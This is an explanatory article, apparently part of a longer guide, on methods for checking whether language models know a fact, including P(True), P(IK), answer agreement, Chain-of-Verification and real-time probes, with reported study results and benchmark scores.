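Showing the model several of its own answers improved its judgement. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas" (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington) and then asks whether James Monroe is right. The improvement was considerable on all the tasks with short answers, but smaller on word problems and programming, where answers are long.

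The list could help by giving the model alternatives to consider and by showing that Jefferson came up twice and Monroe once. If the counts matter most, the model is partly just tallying answers, which a program could do without prompting the model again.

Chat training can distort the probabilities this method depends on. Kadavath and colleagues also tested models further trained on human feedback and found that their probabilities were badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes the probabilities less extreme, largely fixed this.

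Other versions, such as the verdicts that Ye and colleagues score, use a reply in words instead of the probability. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, the model rates its answer from 0 to 1 and gives a reason. The paper calls this rating a "judgment of learning", another term from psychology, but uses it to mean confidence in an answer already given.

### P(IK): training an output to predict success

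To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 30 times with random sampling. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label.

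For an output p, the training penalty for that question is

L(p) = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p).

The loss is smallest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. This is the share of right answers, so training makes the output an estimate of that share even though each label is only "know" or "don't know". For a new question, the researchers read this estimate at the last token, before the model writes anything.

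A high share of right answers doesn't always mean the model knows a fact. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that picked one at random would have a P(IK) of around 0.75.

The training used questions without supporting text, but P(IK) still changed when the researchers added some. The jump from 18% to 78% on the rodeo question was part of a general pattern. Adding the relevant Wikipedia article raised the average P(IK) on TriviaQA questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

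Hints for word problems had a similar effect. P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution, and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. It was lower for hints that led to a wrong answer than for good hints, though the bad hints still partly misled the model. P(IK) therefore seems to estimate whether the model can produce the answer from everything available to it.

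The output worked less well on new kinds of tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's P(IK) after training on trivia alone, and after training on every task in the table except word problems:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
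| Word problems (never trained on) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration suffered more than ranking. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was mostly too low on the other tasks, and on the missing-word task it was low for nearly every question. Training on four tasks fixed that. On word problems, however, the scores went from mostly too low to too high, so a developer can't correct P(IK) on an unfamiliar task by raising every score.

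Some later methods use linear probes, which also read a number from inside the network but don't change its weights. Others ask the model for the same judgement in words, as a yes-or-no answer or a feeling-of-knowing score, so they can be used on models whose weights are not public.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The last method puts the same question to the model several times, with random sampling, and measures how much the answers agree, without asking the model about its knowledge. If the model answers "Jefferson" nine times out of ten, the agreement is 0.9.

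Ye and colleagues use this measure on multiple-choice questions and point out that it doesn't measure whether the model's most frequent answer is correct, so a model can consistently give one answer without having learned the fact. On questions about events after its training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave its most frequent answer 74% of the time on average, but its accuracy was only 34%. The accuracy was low partly because the researchers had kept only questions that the models always got wrong when asked without options.

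Kadavath and colleagues measured the spread of 200 sampled answers with entropy, which is the average of −log P(answer) over the samples. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it gives two answers equally often. On trivia, entropy was lower on average for questions that the model got right.

On programming problems, entropy became a worse guide as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked. Factual questions have a milder version of this problem, since the same answer can be written as "Jefferson" or "Thomas Jefferson". Later methods, which Ye and colleagues mention, therefore group answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

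### Asking before and asking after

In a check before the answer, the model predicts whether it will be able to recall a fact. After an answer is written, the model can examine the answer itself. If the answer names James Monroe as the third president, the model might notice that he served too late, even if it couldn't have said beforehand whether it knew the right name. The later check is closer to verification, and a "false" verdict means only that this answer looks wrong, since the model may still know the right one.

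Models often judge their own knowledge better after answering than before. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, the score given after answering had a higher AUROC than the feeling of knowing, which is given before, in at least six of nine models. In Gemini 3 Flash, the AUROC fell from 0.818 before answering to 0.737 after. Each model attempted only 100 problems, so small differences are weak evidence. These were also reasoning problems, where an attempt can reveal difficulties that weren't obvious at the start, and recalling a name gives a model less evidence of that kind.

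The two scores weren't independent either. When the model rated its answer, it could see its earlier score and the reason for it, as well as its full solution. A high second score might therefore partly reflect consistency with a high first one.

To verify an answer, a model also needs to know something it can check the answer against. Ye and colleagues found that the verdicts of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 84% on academic texts from its training data. On questions about later events, the model judged its answers correctly only 53 to 55% of the time, little better than chance. Having it reason step by step lowered this to 49 to 51%.

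A check made before the answer can still turn into verification if the model is allowed to think during it. *AdaSearch* gives an example in which a model is asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, a Victorian novel by Mary Elizabeth Braddon. During the check, the model recalled that the author was "Mrs. Wilkie Collins", said it could confirm this, and concluded that its knowledge was sufficient. It then gave the same name as its answer. Because the model was judging an answer it had just made up, the check had the weaknesses of P(True) even though it came before the official answer. The feeling-of-knowing prompt prevents this, at least in the text, by forbidding the model to solve the problem.

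### One question in four formats

Suppose we put the question about *Lady Audley's Secret* to a model in four of these formats. All the outputs in this table are invented:

| Format | Invented output | Score | Passes at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | P(Yes) = 0.42, P(No) = 0.28 | 0.42/0.70 = 0.60 | Yes |
| Feeling of knowing | 0.35, "Victorian novel, but several authors seem possible" | 0.35 | No |
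| P(True) for "Wilkie Collins" | P(A) = 0.72, P(B) = 0.18 | 0.72/0.90 = 0.80 | Yes |
| Agreement among ten answers | Wilkie Collins 6, Mary Elizabeth Braddon 3, Ellen Wood 1 | 6/10 = 0.60 | Yes |

Three of the ten sampled answers are right, so the best estimate of the next answer's chance of being right is 0.3. The feeling-of-knowing score is closest to 0.3, and a system that used any of the other scores would probably tell the user that Wilkie Collins wrote the book.

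The scores differ partly because they measure different things. The agreement of 0.6 is how often the model gives its most common answer, which is wrong here. P(True) applies only to "Wilkie Collins", and in a separate call the model could give "Mary Elizabeth Braddon" 0.85. The two answers can't both be right, but nothing in the method makes their probabilities add up to 1. The yes-or-no question and the feeling of knowing measure roughly the same thing, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.35 comes from the wording and from how the model uses each scale.

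Real models are inconsistent in this way too. Based on the figures that Park and colleagues report for Qwen2.5 7B, the yes-or-no question and the "I don't know" option must have given opposite results on at least 27% of trivia questions.

### What each format requires

The formats also differ in how many model calls they need and what access to the model they require. The call counts in the table exclude the call that writes the user's answer.

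| Format | Extra calls | Needs token probabilities? | Exposure to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 1 | Only for a finer score | High; the model may take it as a request for the answer |
| Feeling of knowing | 1 | No | High; depends on how the prompt explains the scale |
| "I don't know" option | None | No | High; the instruction can change the answer as well |
| Stated percentage | 1, or none if the model gives it with the answer | No | High, for the same reason as the feeling of knowing |
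| P(True) | 1, or 5 if the model sees five of its own answers | Yes | Moderate; the reply is a fixed choice, but examples affect calibration |
| P(IK) | 1 pass over the question, with no text written | No, but training it requires the weights | Low for the check, which has no wording of its own, but the type of task matters |
| Agreement | N − 1 for N answers | Only for the entropy in its original form | Low for the check, but the wording of the user's question still matters |

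A developer who gets only text from a commercial model can't use P(True) in its original form or train P(IK). The developer can still count how often the model repeats an answer, which requires no question about knowledge, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. Asking for a yes-or-no answer or a score is much cheaper. The result depends on the prompt, so the developer should choose the threshold using graded answers from the same model with the same wording, and check it again after changing either.

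## How is the check kept apart from the writing of the answer?

A knowledge check that runs before the model has written anything can't be influenced by the answer. Checking first works for a question about a single fact. But when a user asks for a biography, the system can't predict which dates, places and employers the text will mention, so it usually has to check claims that the model has already made. The draft can then affect the model's judgement of those claims, and developers have tried several ways to prevent this.

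### How a draft affects what follows

A model predicts each token from all the text before it, so a false sentence in its draft influences what it writes next just as a true one would. If the draft wrongly places a chemist at Harvard, the model is more likely to write more about Harvard.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working them out. Some asked whether a number is prime, some whether a US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, and some whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models started with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, were often wrong, and then gave false reasons. GPT-4 said that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 is not a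 factor of 9677.

When the researchers asked about the false reasons alone, in new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models had made many claims that they could have rejected. The questions favour this result, because the right answer to the prime number questions in the new session was always "no", and a model that leaned towards "no" would have scored well. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, it had built on an earlier false step about 95% of the time.

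In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a cleaner test of whether a visible answer affects later judgement. They had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then prompted it for a final choice, showing it either its first answer or "xx" in its place. Some of these second prompts also contained advice, supposedly from another model.

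Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Its confidence in its first answer was almost perfectly calibrated when that answer was hidden, but about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. In a very easy task (picking the even number), the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had put in place of its own, so it wasn't simply copying.

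The apparent author of a text matters too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − P(right | error in its own reply) / P(right | error in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%, so a developer can sometimes get a correction without starting a new conversation.

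Tsui inserted those errors on purpose. When Tsui instead moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. Zhang and colleagues' much higher figures come from claims the models had invented to defend a hasty yes or no. For ordinary factual errors, separation probably helps in a minority of cases.

In long texts, false claims tend to follow one another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long answers from the open Qwen3 models that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. That model's claims were unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

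Neighbouring claims often concern the same part of a topic, so some of this may come from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from the earlier error. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the models' token probabilities. This adjustment removed 35 to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, but the stronger model's knowledge may account for part of that reduction.

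*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in 150 real conversations, models also relied too heavily on their earlier replies, in about 14% of turns. Most often, they stuck to an earlier reply after the user had tried to correct it.

### Degrees of separation

A developer can separate the check from the answer to different degrees:

| Arrangement | What the model sees during the check | Remaining problem |
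|---|---|---|
| A line in the same prompt, such as "if you know" | The question and whatever it has written so far | The system can't withhold the answer if the model doesn't know |
| A hidden reasoning stage | The question and its own thoughts | A guess in the thoughts can affect both the verdict and the answer |
| A second round in the same conversation | The question and the full draft | The model tends to stand by its answer |
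| A fresh conversation that includes the draft | The draft without its history | A plausible false claim can still mislead the model |
| A call that never sees the draft | One question about one fact | The weights are the same, so a false belief can recur |

Any of these can be combined with a different output format, but the format limits only what the model writes. In AwarenessBench, Li and colleagues have the model answer a question, then ask in a second round whether it knows how to solve the problem. It may reply only "yes" or "no", so it can't write a new draft there, but it has already answered the question.

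An instruction doesn't guarantee separation either. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a test of correction methods, uses a prompt that tells the model to answer independently of any previous responses. But the model still reads those responses if they remain in the conversation. A program can separate the steps more reliably by leaving the previous responses out of the model's input.

A fresh conversation that still includes the draft may not help much. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into a total of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that the model reports). The model scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in a single review with the full history, a difference that could easily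 be chance. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session.

The first version of Song's paper reported that the fresh session also had a clear advantage over the single review. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs, and excluding a run whose records were of uncertain origin. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the data, points out that the two conditions also differ in whether the reviewer can see the original request. It also describes another experiment by Song, in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. Reviewing the same text repeatedly is therefore a poor substitute for a check that doesn't depend on the text.

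### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed a method that can keep the draft out of the check entirely. It uses a single model and no outside sources:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A new prompt shows it the request and the draft, and asks for questions that would test the draft's claims.
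3. The model answers these verification questions.
4. A final prompt shows it the draft together with the questions and answers, and the model writes a corrected version.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, the model answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. Of these three, only Trump remains in the final list.

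The researchers compared four versions of the third step. In the *joint* version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. In the *two-step* version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The *factored* version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. The *factor+revise* version adds a prompt for each question, in which the model compares the answer with the draft and states whether they agree.

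They tested these versions on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. The first two tests ask for lists and measure precision. The third asks questions that each have several answers, and uses F1. The fourth asks for biographies and uses FActScore, the percentage of individual facts that an automatic fact-checker finds support for.

| Version | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Questions with several answers | Biographies |
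|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped in every test, but for biographies it added less than the other two steps. The joint version added 4.9 points, hiding the draft added another 2.9, and the explicit comparison added 7.7. The list tests had only about 55 questions each, too few to tell whether the two-step or the factored version is better.

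Factor+revise also shortened the biographies, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the scores gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per biography before, and 8.8 and 3.5 after. The method therefore removed about half of the unsupported facts but few of the supported ones.

Scores like these should be read with some caution. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that FActScore and similar measures give credit for any supported claim, even one unrelated to the request. In its tests of methods for training models to be more factual, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The choice of evidence source or judging model changed the results more than any of the methods did. Dhuliawala and colleagues scored all versions of Chain-of-Verification in the same way, so the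 gain is more trustworthy than the scores.

About 17% of the names in Llama's draft lists for the Wikidata test were right, but the model answered about 70% of the verification questions about those names correctly. The draft can't be the only reason for the difference, because recalling where a given politician was born is usually easier than recalling politicians who were born in a given city. Models in the WikiProfile tests likewise did better on direct questions than on reverse ones.

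The wording of the verification questions also matters. With the factored version, precision on the category lists was 0.22 for open questions and 0.19 for yes-or-no questions. A question like "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim, so it puts part of the draft into a call that should not contain any of it. Dhuliawala and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims in yes-or-no questions, whether they were right or wrong.

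The comparison step can make its own mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues imagine a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and a verification question about when Texas seceded from Mexico, which the model answers with 1836. They expect the comparison to report an inconsistency. But both dates are right, since they belong to different events, and a system that acted on this report would delete a true statement.

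### A five-claim biography

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ilse Brandvik, an invented Norwegian chemist. The model drafts five claims, turns each into an open question, and answers each question in a separate call:

| Claim in the draft | Question, without the draft | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Bergen in 1931 | Where and when was Ilse Brandvik born? | Bergen, 1931 | Keep |
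| She studied in Oslo | Where did Ilse Brandvik study? | Oslo | Keep |
| She became a professor in Trondheim | Where was Ilse Brandvik a professor? | Uppsala | Remove |
| She won a national science medal in 1974 | Which prizes did Ilse Brandvik win? | None that I know of | Remove |
| She wrote the textbook *Salts in Solution* | Who wrote *Salts in Solution*? | Ilse Brandvik | Keep |

The model then writes: "Ilse Brandvik, born in Bergen in 1931, was a Norwegian chemist. She studied in Oslo and wrote the textbook *Salts in Solution*." If the final prompt contains only the three surviving claims, the model can't copy the others back in from the draft. The original method is less strict, because its final prompt also includes the draft.

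For the professorship, the system could have replaced Trondheim with Uppsala, but one disagreement doesn't show which answer is right. The model may also switch answers too readily. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and gave it opposing advice, its confidence changed about 2.6 times as much as the advice justified. Leaving the claim out is safer unless the model gives the same answer repeatedly.

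With five claims to check, the factor+revise version makes 13 model calls: one for the draft, one for the questions, five for the answers, five for the comparisons and one for the rewrite. The factored version makes eight and the joint version three. The system can run the separate questions at the same time, so the user waits less than if the calls ran one after another.

### When every call repeats the same error

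Suppose that one of Brandvik's colleagues wrote *Salts in Solution*, and that the model learned the wrong name in training. It makes the mistake in the draft and again in the separate call, because both use the same weights. If the two claims that the check removed were also false, the share of true claims rises from two in five to two in three. But the wrong name is still in a text that has passed verification, and asking in ten new conversations would probably produce it every time.

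*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, describes a related problem. If the check relies on the same evidence as the original answer, the model may just judge nearly the same problem again, now with a plausible answer in front of it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering, and argues for adding outside documents.

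A test in chemistry supports this concern. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for facts such as molecular formulas and formation energies. Chain-of-Verification did not improve the results for any type of fact. When the models simply criticised and revised their own answers, errors in formation energies rose from 31% to 38%. When a program checked the formulas against databases and gave the model the correct value after a failed check, errors in formulas fell from 22% to 4%.

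Polat and colleagues break the result down with a short equation. Let e₀ be the share of wrong claims at the start. The check flags a share d of the wrong claims, and the model repairs a share r of those. The check also flags a share f of the right claims by mistake, and the model spoils a share b of those. The share of wrong claims afterwards is

e₁ = e₀(1 − d·r) + (1 − e₀)·f·b.

For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, d was 0.82 and r was 0.97. Assuming no correct claims were made wrong, e₁ = 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) ≈ 0.045, close to the observed 4%. If the model has never learned a fact and has no outside source, r is close to zero, so even a check that flags every error leaves e₁ almost equal to e₀.

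Checking can improve a biography even when the model doesn't know the correct fact, because the model can leave out a claim it doubts. It can't leave out a formula that someone has asked for. This may be one reason Chain-of-Verification improved Llama's biographies in 2023 but didn't help these much newer models in chemistry.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Even when a check correctly finds that a model knows a fact, the model may write something else in its answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied this in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and counted the fact as known only if all six answers were right. By this test, the models knew the answers to about two thirds of the questions from TriviaQA and one third of those from Natural Questions.

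They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. The "realistic" prompts contained ordinary instructions or requests for help, and the "truthful" ones asked for accuracy. The "persona" prompts imitated particular kinds of speaker, such as a hesitant user. A fourth kind, full of typing errors, told a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. The table gives the range of error rates over the three models:

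| Prompt | Known TriviaQA questions answered wrongly | Known Natural Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

The ordinary prompts were almost as harmful as the odd ones. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt began "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

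Six right answers don't prove that a model would always be right. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of getting it right six times in a row, so some of these errors would have occurred even with the same prompt. The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three.

Another experiment suggests that the distinction between known and unknown facts is still real. Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations in a direction associated with right answers, which adds no outside facts. This corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5 to 7% on questions that the models had never answered correctly.

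At these rates, even a perfect knowledge check would not prevent every error. If it passed 1,000 known questions like those in Natural Questions and the model then answered them under a realistic prompt, about 70 to 105 answers would be wrong. A second check on the model's confidence in its answer would catch only some of these, because 9 to 43% of the models' wrong answers to known questions had high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

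The errors also varied with the prompt. For any two kinds of prompt, only 29 to 47% of the questions that the same model got wrong with at least one were questions it got wrong with both. A developer who changes the prompt for the answer should therefore retest the check, just as they would after changing the check's own wording.

### Monitoring while the model writes

The longer a false claim stays in a text, the harder it can be to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied systems in which several models work on a text in turn, so that a false fact first becomes part of a story and then part of its conclusions. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points over four stages. The share of false claims that survived was 42 percentage points lower when the same tools checked the text between stages instead of at the end.

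Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, check even earlier, while the model is writing. They attach a linear probe to the network that reads the activations hᵢ at each token and gives the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail:

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets w and b. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token is wrong, so the score for a name or date is the highest score of any of its tokens. The probe needs no extra calls and adds very little computation.

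To train the check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label the names, dates and other details in thousands of long answers as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling caught 81% of the errors the researchers had inserted into passages from Wikipedia, but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the labels are therefore wrong, which affects both the training and the measured results.

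On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly changes the model's weights had 0.90. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread, had 0.71. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true details, the better probe caught 72% of false ones. In a text with 30 true and 10 false details, it would flag about three true ones and seven false ones.

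The probe can also stop an answer partway through. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the system said "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed a threshold, the remaining answers were more accurate. But Obeso and colleagues report that reducing hallucinations meaningfully also loses about half of the right answers, which they consider impractical.

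The method is designed to catch invented details and may miss false connections between real ones. If Ilse Brandvik and *Salts in Solution* both existed, a false claim that she wrote the book would contain no invented name for the probe to detect.

False claims may also be harder to detect when they follow other false claims. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on these later claims than on the first false claim in a series, because the model quickly becomes confident again. A trained probe may not have this weakness, because it uses activations instead of the spread of answers.

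A system could also combine monitoring with separate questions by running the probe on the whole text and asking verification questions only about the details the probe flags. In the example with 40 details, that would mean ten questions instead of 40, though the three false details that the probe missed would stay in the text.

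## How accurate are models' judgements of what they know?

Researchers measure these judgements in two ways. One is to ask a model whether it knows an answer, then check its reply against how well it answers the question (stated self-assessment). The other is to give it hard questions and count how often it declines instead of answering wrongly (observed abstention). A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because it may say that it doesn't know something and still invent an answer when asked.

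### Stated judgements on expert-level questions

AwarenessBench, the set of cognitive tests by Li and colleagues, includes a task on the boundaries of a model's knowledge. It uses 453 very hard questions. Of these, 198 come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to challenge the strongest models. After answering each question, the model judges whether it can answer that question correctly. According to the paper's appendix, the model makes this judgement in a separate dialogue, so its earlier answer shouldn't influence the judgement.

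The researchers repeat this five times per question, which gives 2,265 pairs of answers and verdicts for each model. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which the verdict matches the outcome. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, but the newest of its 18 models are from August 2025.

| Model | Release | Verdict matches outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | May 2025 | 66% |
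| DeepSeek R1 | May 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | May 2025 | 56% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 49% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | March 2025 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | August 2025 | 35% |
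| GPT-5 Chat | August 2025 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | July 2024 | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 28% |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 26% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 24% |

(The paper lists these figures under self-awareness, in a comparison where this task appears to be the only one counted.)

Thirteen of the 18 models did worse than chance, which would score about 50%, probably because they were overconfident. Claude 3 Haiku's verdict was wrong 76% of the time. Unless it answered at least 38% of these questions correctly, most of those errors must be cases in which it said it knew the answer and then got the question wrong.

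The score also depends heavily on how many questions a model can answer. Let a be the share it answers correctly, h the share of those for which it says yes, and f the share of its wrong answers for which it also says yes. The score is then

s = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − f).

Suppose two models output "yes" for every question they get right and for 95% of those they get wrong. If one answers 25% of the questions correctly, it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 29%. If the other answers 55% correctly, it scores 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 57%. The second score is about twice as high, although both models detect only 5% of their errors. A third model that answered 25% correctly and always output "no" would score 75%, more than any model in the table.

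Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off may therefore have come first because it answered "no" more often. The scores alone don't show whether it was better at identifying which questions it could answer. Differences of a few points in the table could also be due to chance, since five attempts at one question provide less information than one attempt at each of five different questions.

Li and colleagues gave a smaller version of the benchmark to high-school students, PhD students and engineers, with 12 people in each group. On self-awareness, the lowest-scoring group scored 50.6% higher than the median model. That figure is imprecise because people answered only 15 of the knowledge-boundary questions. Still, people plausibly do better here, since a high-school student can usually tell that a question about research-level physics is beyond them.

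On easier questions, models often underestimate what they know. In tests by Park and colleagues, for example, GPT 5.2 correctly answered more than half of the trivia questions that it had reported not knowing. The studies used different models and prompts, but together their results suggest that models don't adjust their judgements enough for a question's difficulty. If a developer sets a threshold using easy questions, the system may therefore be overconfident on hard ones.

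### Small changes that reverse the verdict

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested whether a verdict on a model's knowledge stays the same when the question changes only in unimportant ways. They applied six methods for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge to open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations. They then added spaces or typing errors, shuffled the answer options, or put one simple worked example before the question.

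To compare two versions of a prompt, let R₁ and R₂ be the sets of questions that a method flags as gaps under each version, and A₁ and A₂ the sets it passes. The overlap of the flagged questions is

|R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|,

which is the number flagged both times divided by the number flagged at least once. The overlap of the passed questions is calculated in the same way. The main measure is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, 2xy/(x + y), which is low if either one is low.

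The table shows what happened when the researchers shuffled the MMLU options for Mistral 7B, a small open model:

| How the method detects a gap | Mean overlap | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has a low token probability | 0.40 | 75% |
| The model states low confidence in its answer | 0.61 | 76% |
| A classifier trained on the model's activations predicts an error | 0.60 | 81% |
| The model chooses an added "none of the above" option | 0.39 | 93% |
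| The model says it needs more information | 0.62 | 89% |
| The model judges its own answer to be wrong | 0.46 | 63% |

According to the paper's summary, shuffling the options can reduce agreement to around 40%. This figure is the mean overlap, not the share of verdicts that stayed the same, which was 75% with token probabilities. The problem is mostly with the flagged questions. The paper's figures imply that out of 1,000 questions, the method flagged roughly 350 under at least one order of the options, but only about 100 under both. A flagged question was therefore more likely than not to pass after shuffling.

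Some of these changes may be justified, because shuffling can lead a model to choose a different answer, and a method that judges the answer should then sometimes give a different verdict. But verdicts also sometimes stayed the same when the answer changed. Adding a worked example barely changed the token-probability method's verdicts for Mistral, with a mean overlap of 0.97. Yet among the questions that passed both times, Mistral gave the same answer only 68% of the time. In the other cases, the method counted the answer as known both times, although at least one of the two answers must have been wrong.

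The worked example had the strongest effect on the method in which the model is asked whether it needs more information. With extra spaces, the mean overlap was 0.74 for Mistral and 0.86 for Llama 3.1 8B, but with the example it was only 0.04 and 0.09. The example showed a simple question for which the model needed no more information, so the answer was "No". The researchers think the models copied this answer even when they were uncertain.

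Different methods can also contradict each other about the same model and question. For Mistral, stated confidence and the "none of the above" option gave the same verdict on 54% of the MMLU questions, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips, but on only 7% of the HellaSwag questions. Agreement that low arises when one method passes nearly everything the other flags, and Zhao and colleagues report that the methods flagged very different shares of the questions. Depending on the method, a system built on this model could answer nearly all of the HellaSwag questions or very few of them.

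Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Some methods gave less consistent results on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the versions with 1 or 3 billion. All of these models are well behind today's best, and newer models may be more consistent. Open questions also have no answer options to shuffle. Even so, a published accuracy figure applies only to the wording and method that produced it.

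### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

The most recent figures for leading models concern observed abstention and come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual knowledge, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The model answers from its weights and may decline to answer, but nobody asks it separately whether it knows the answer.

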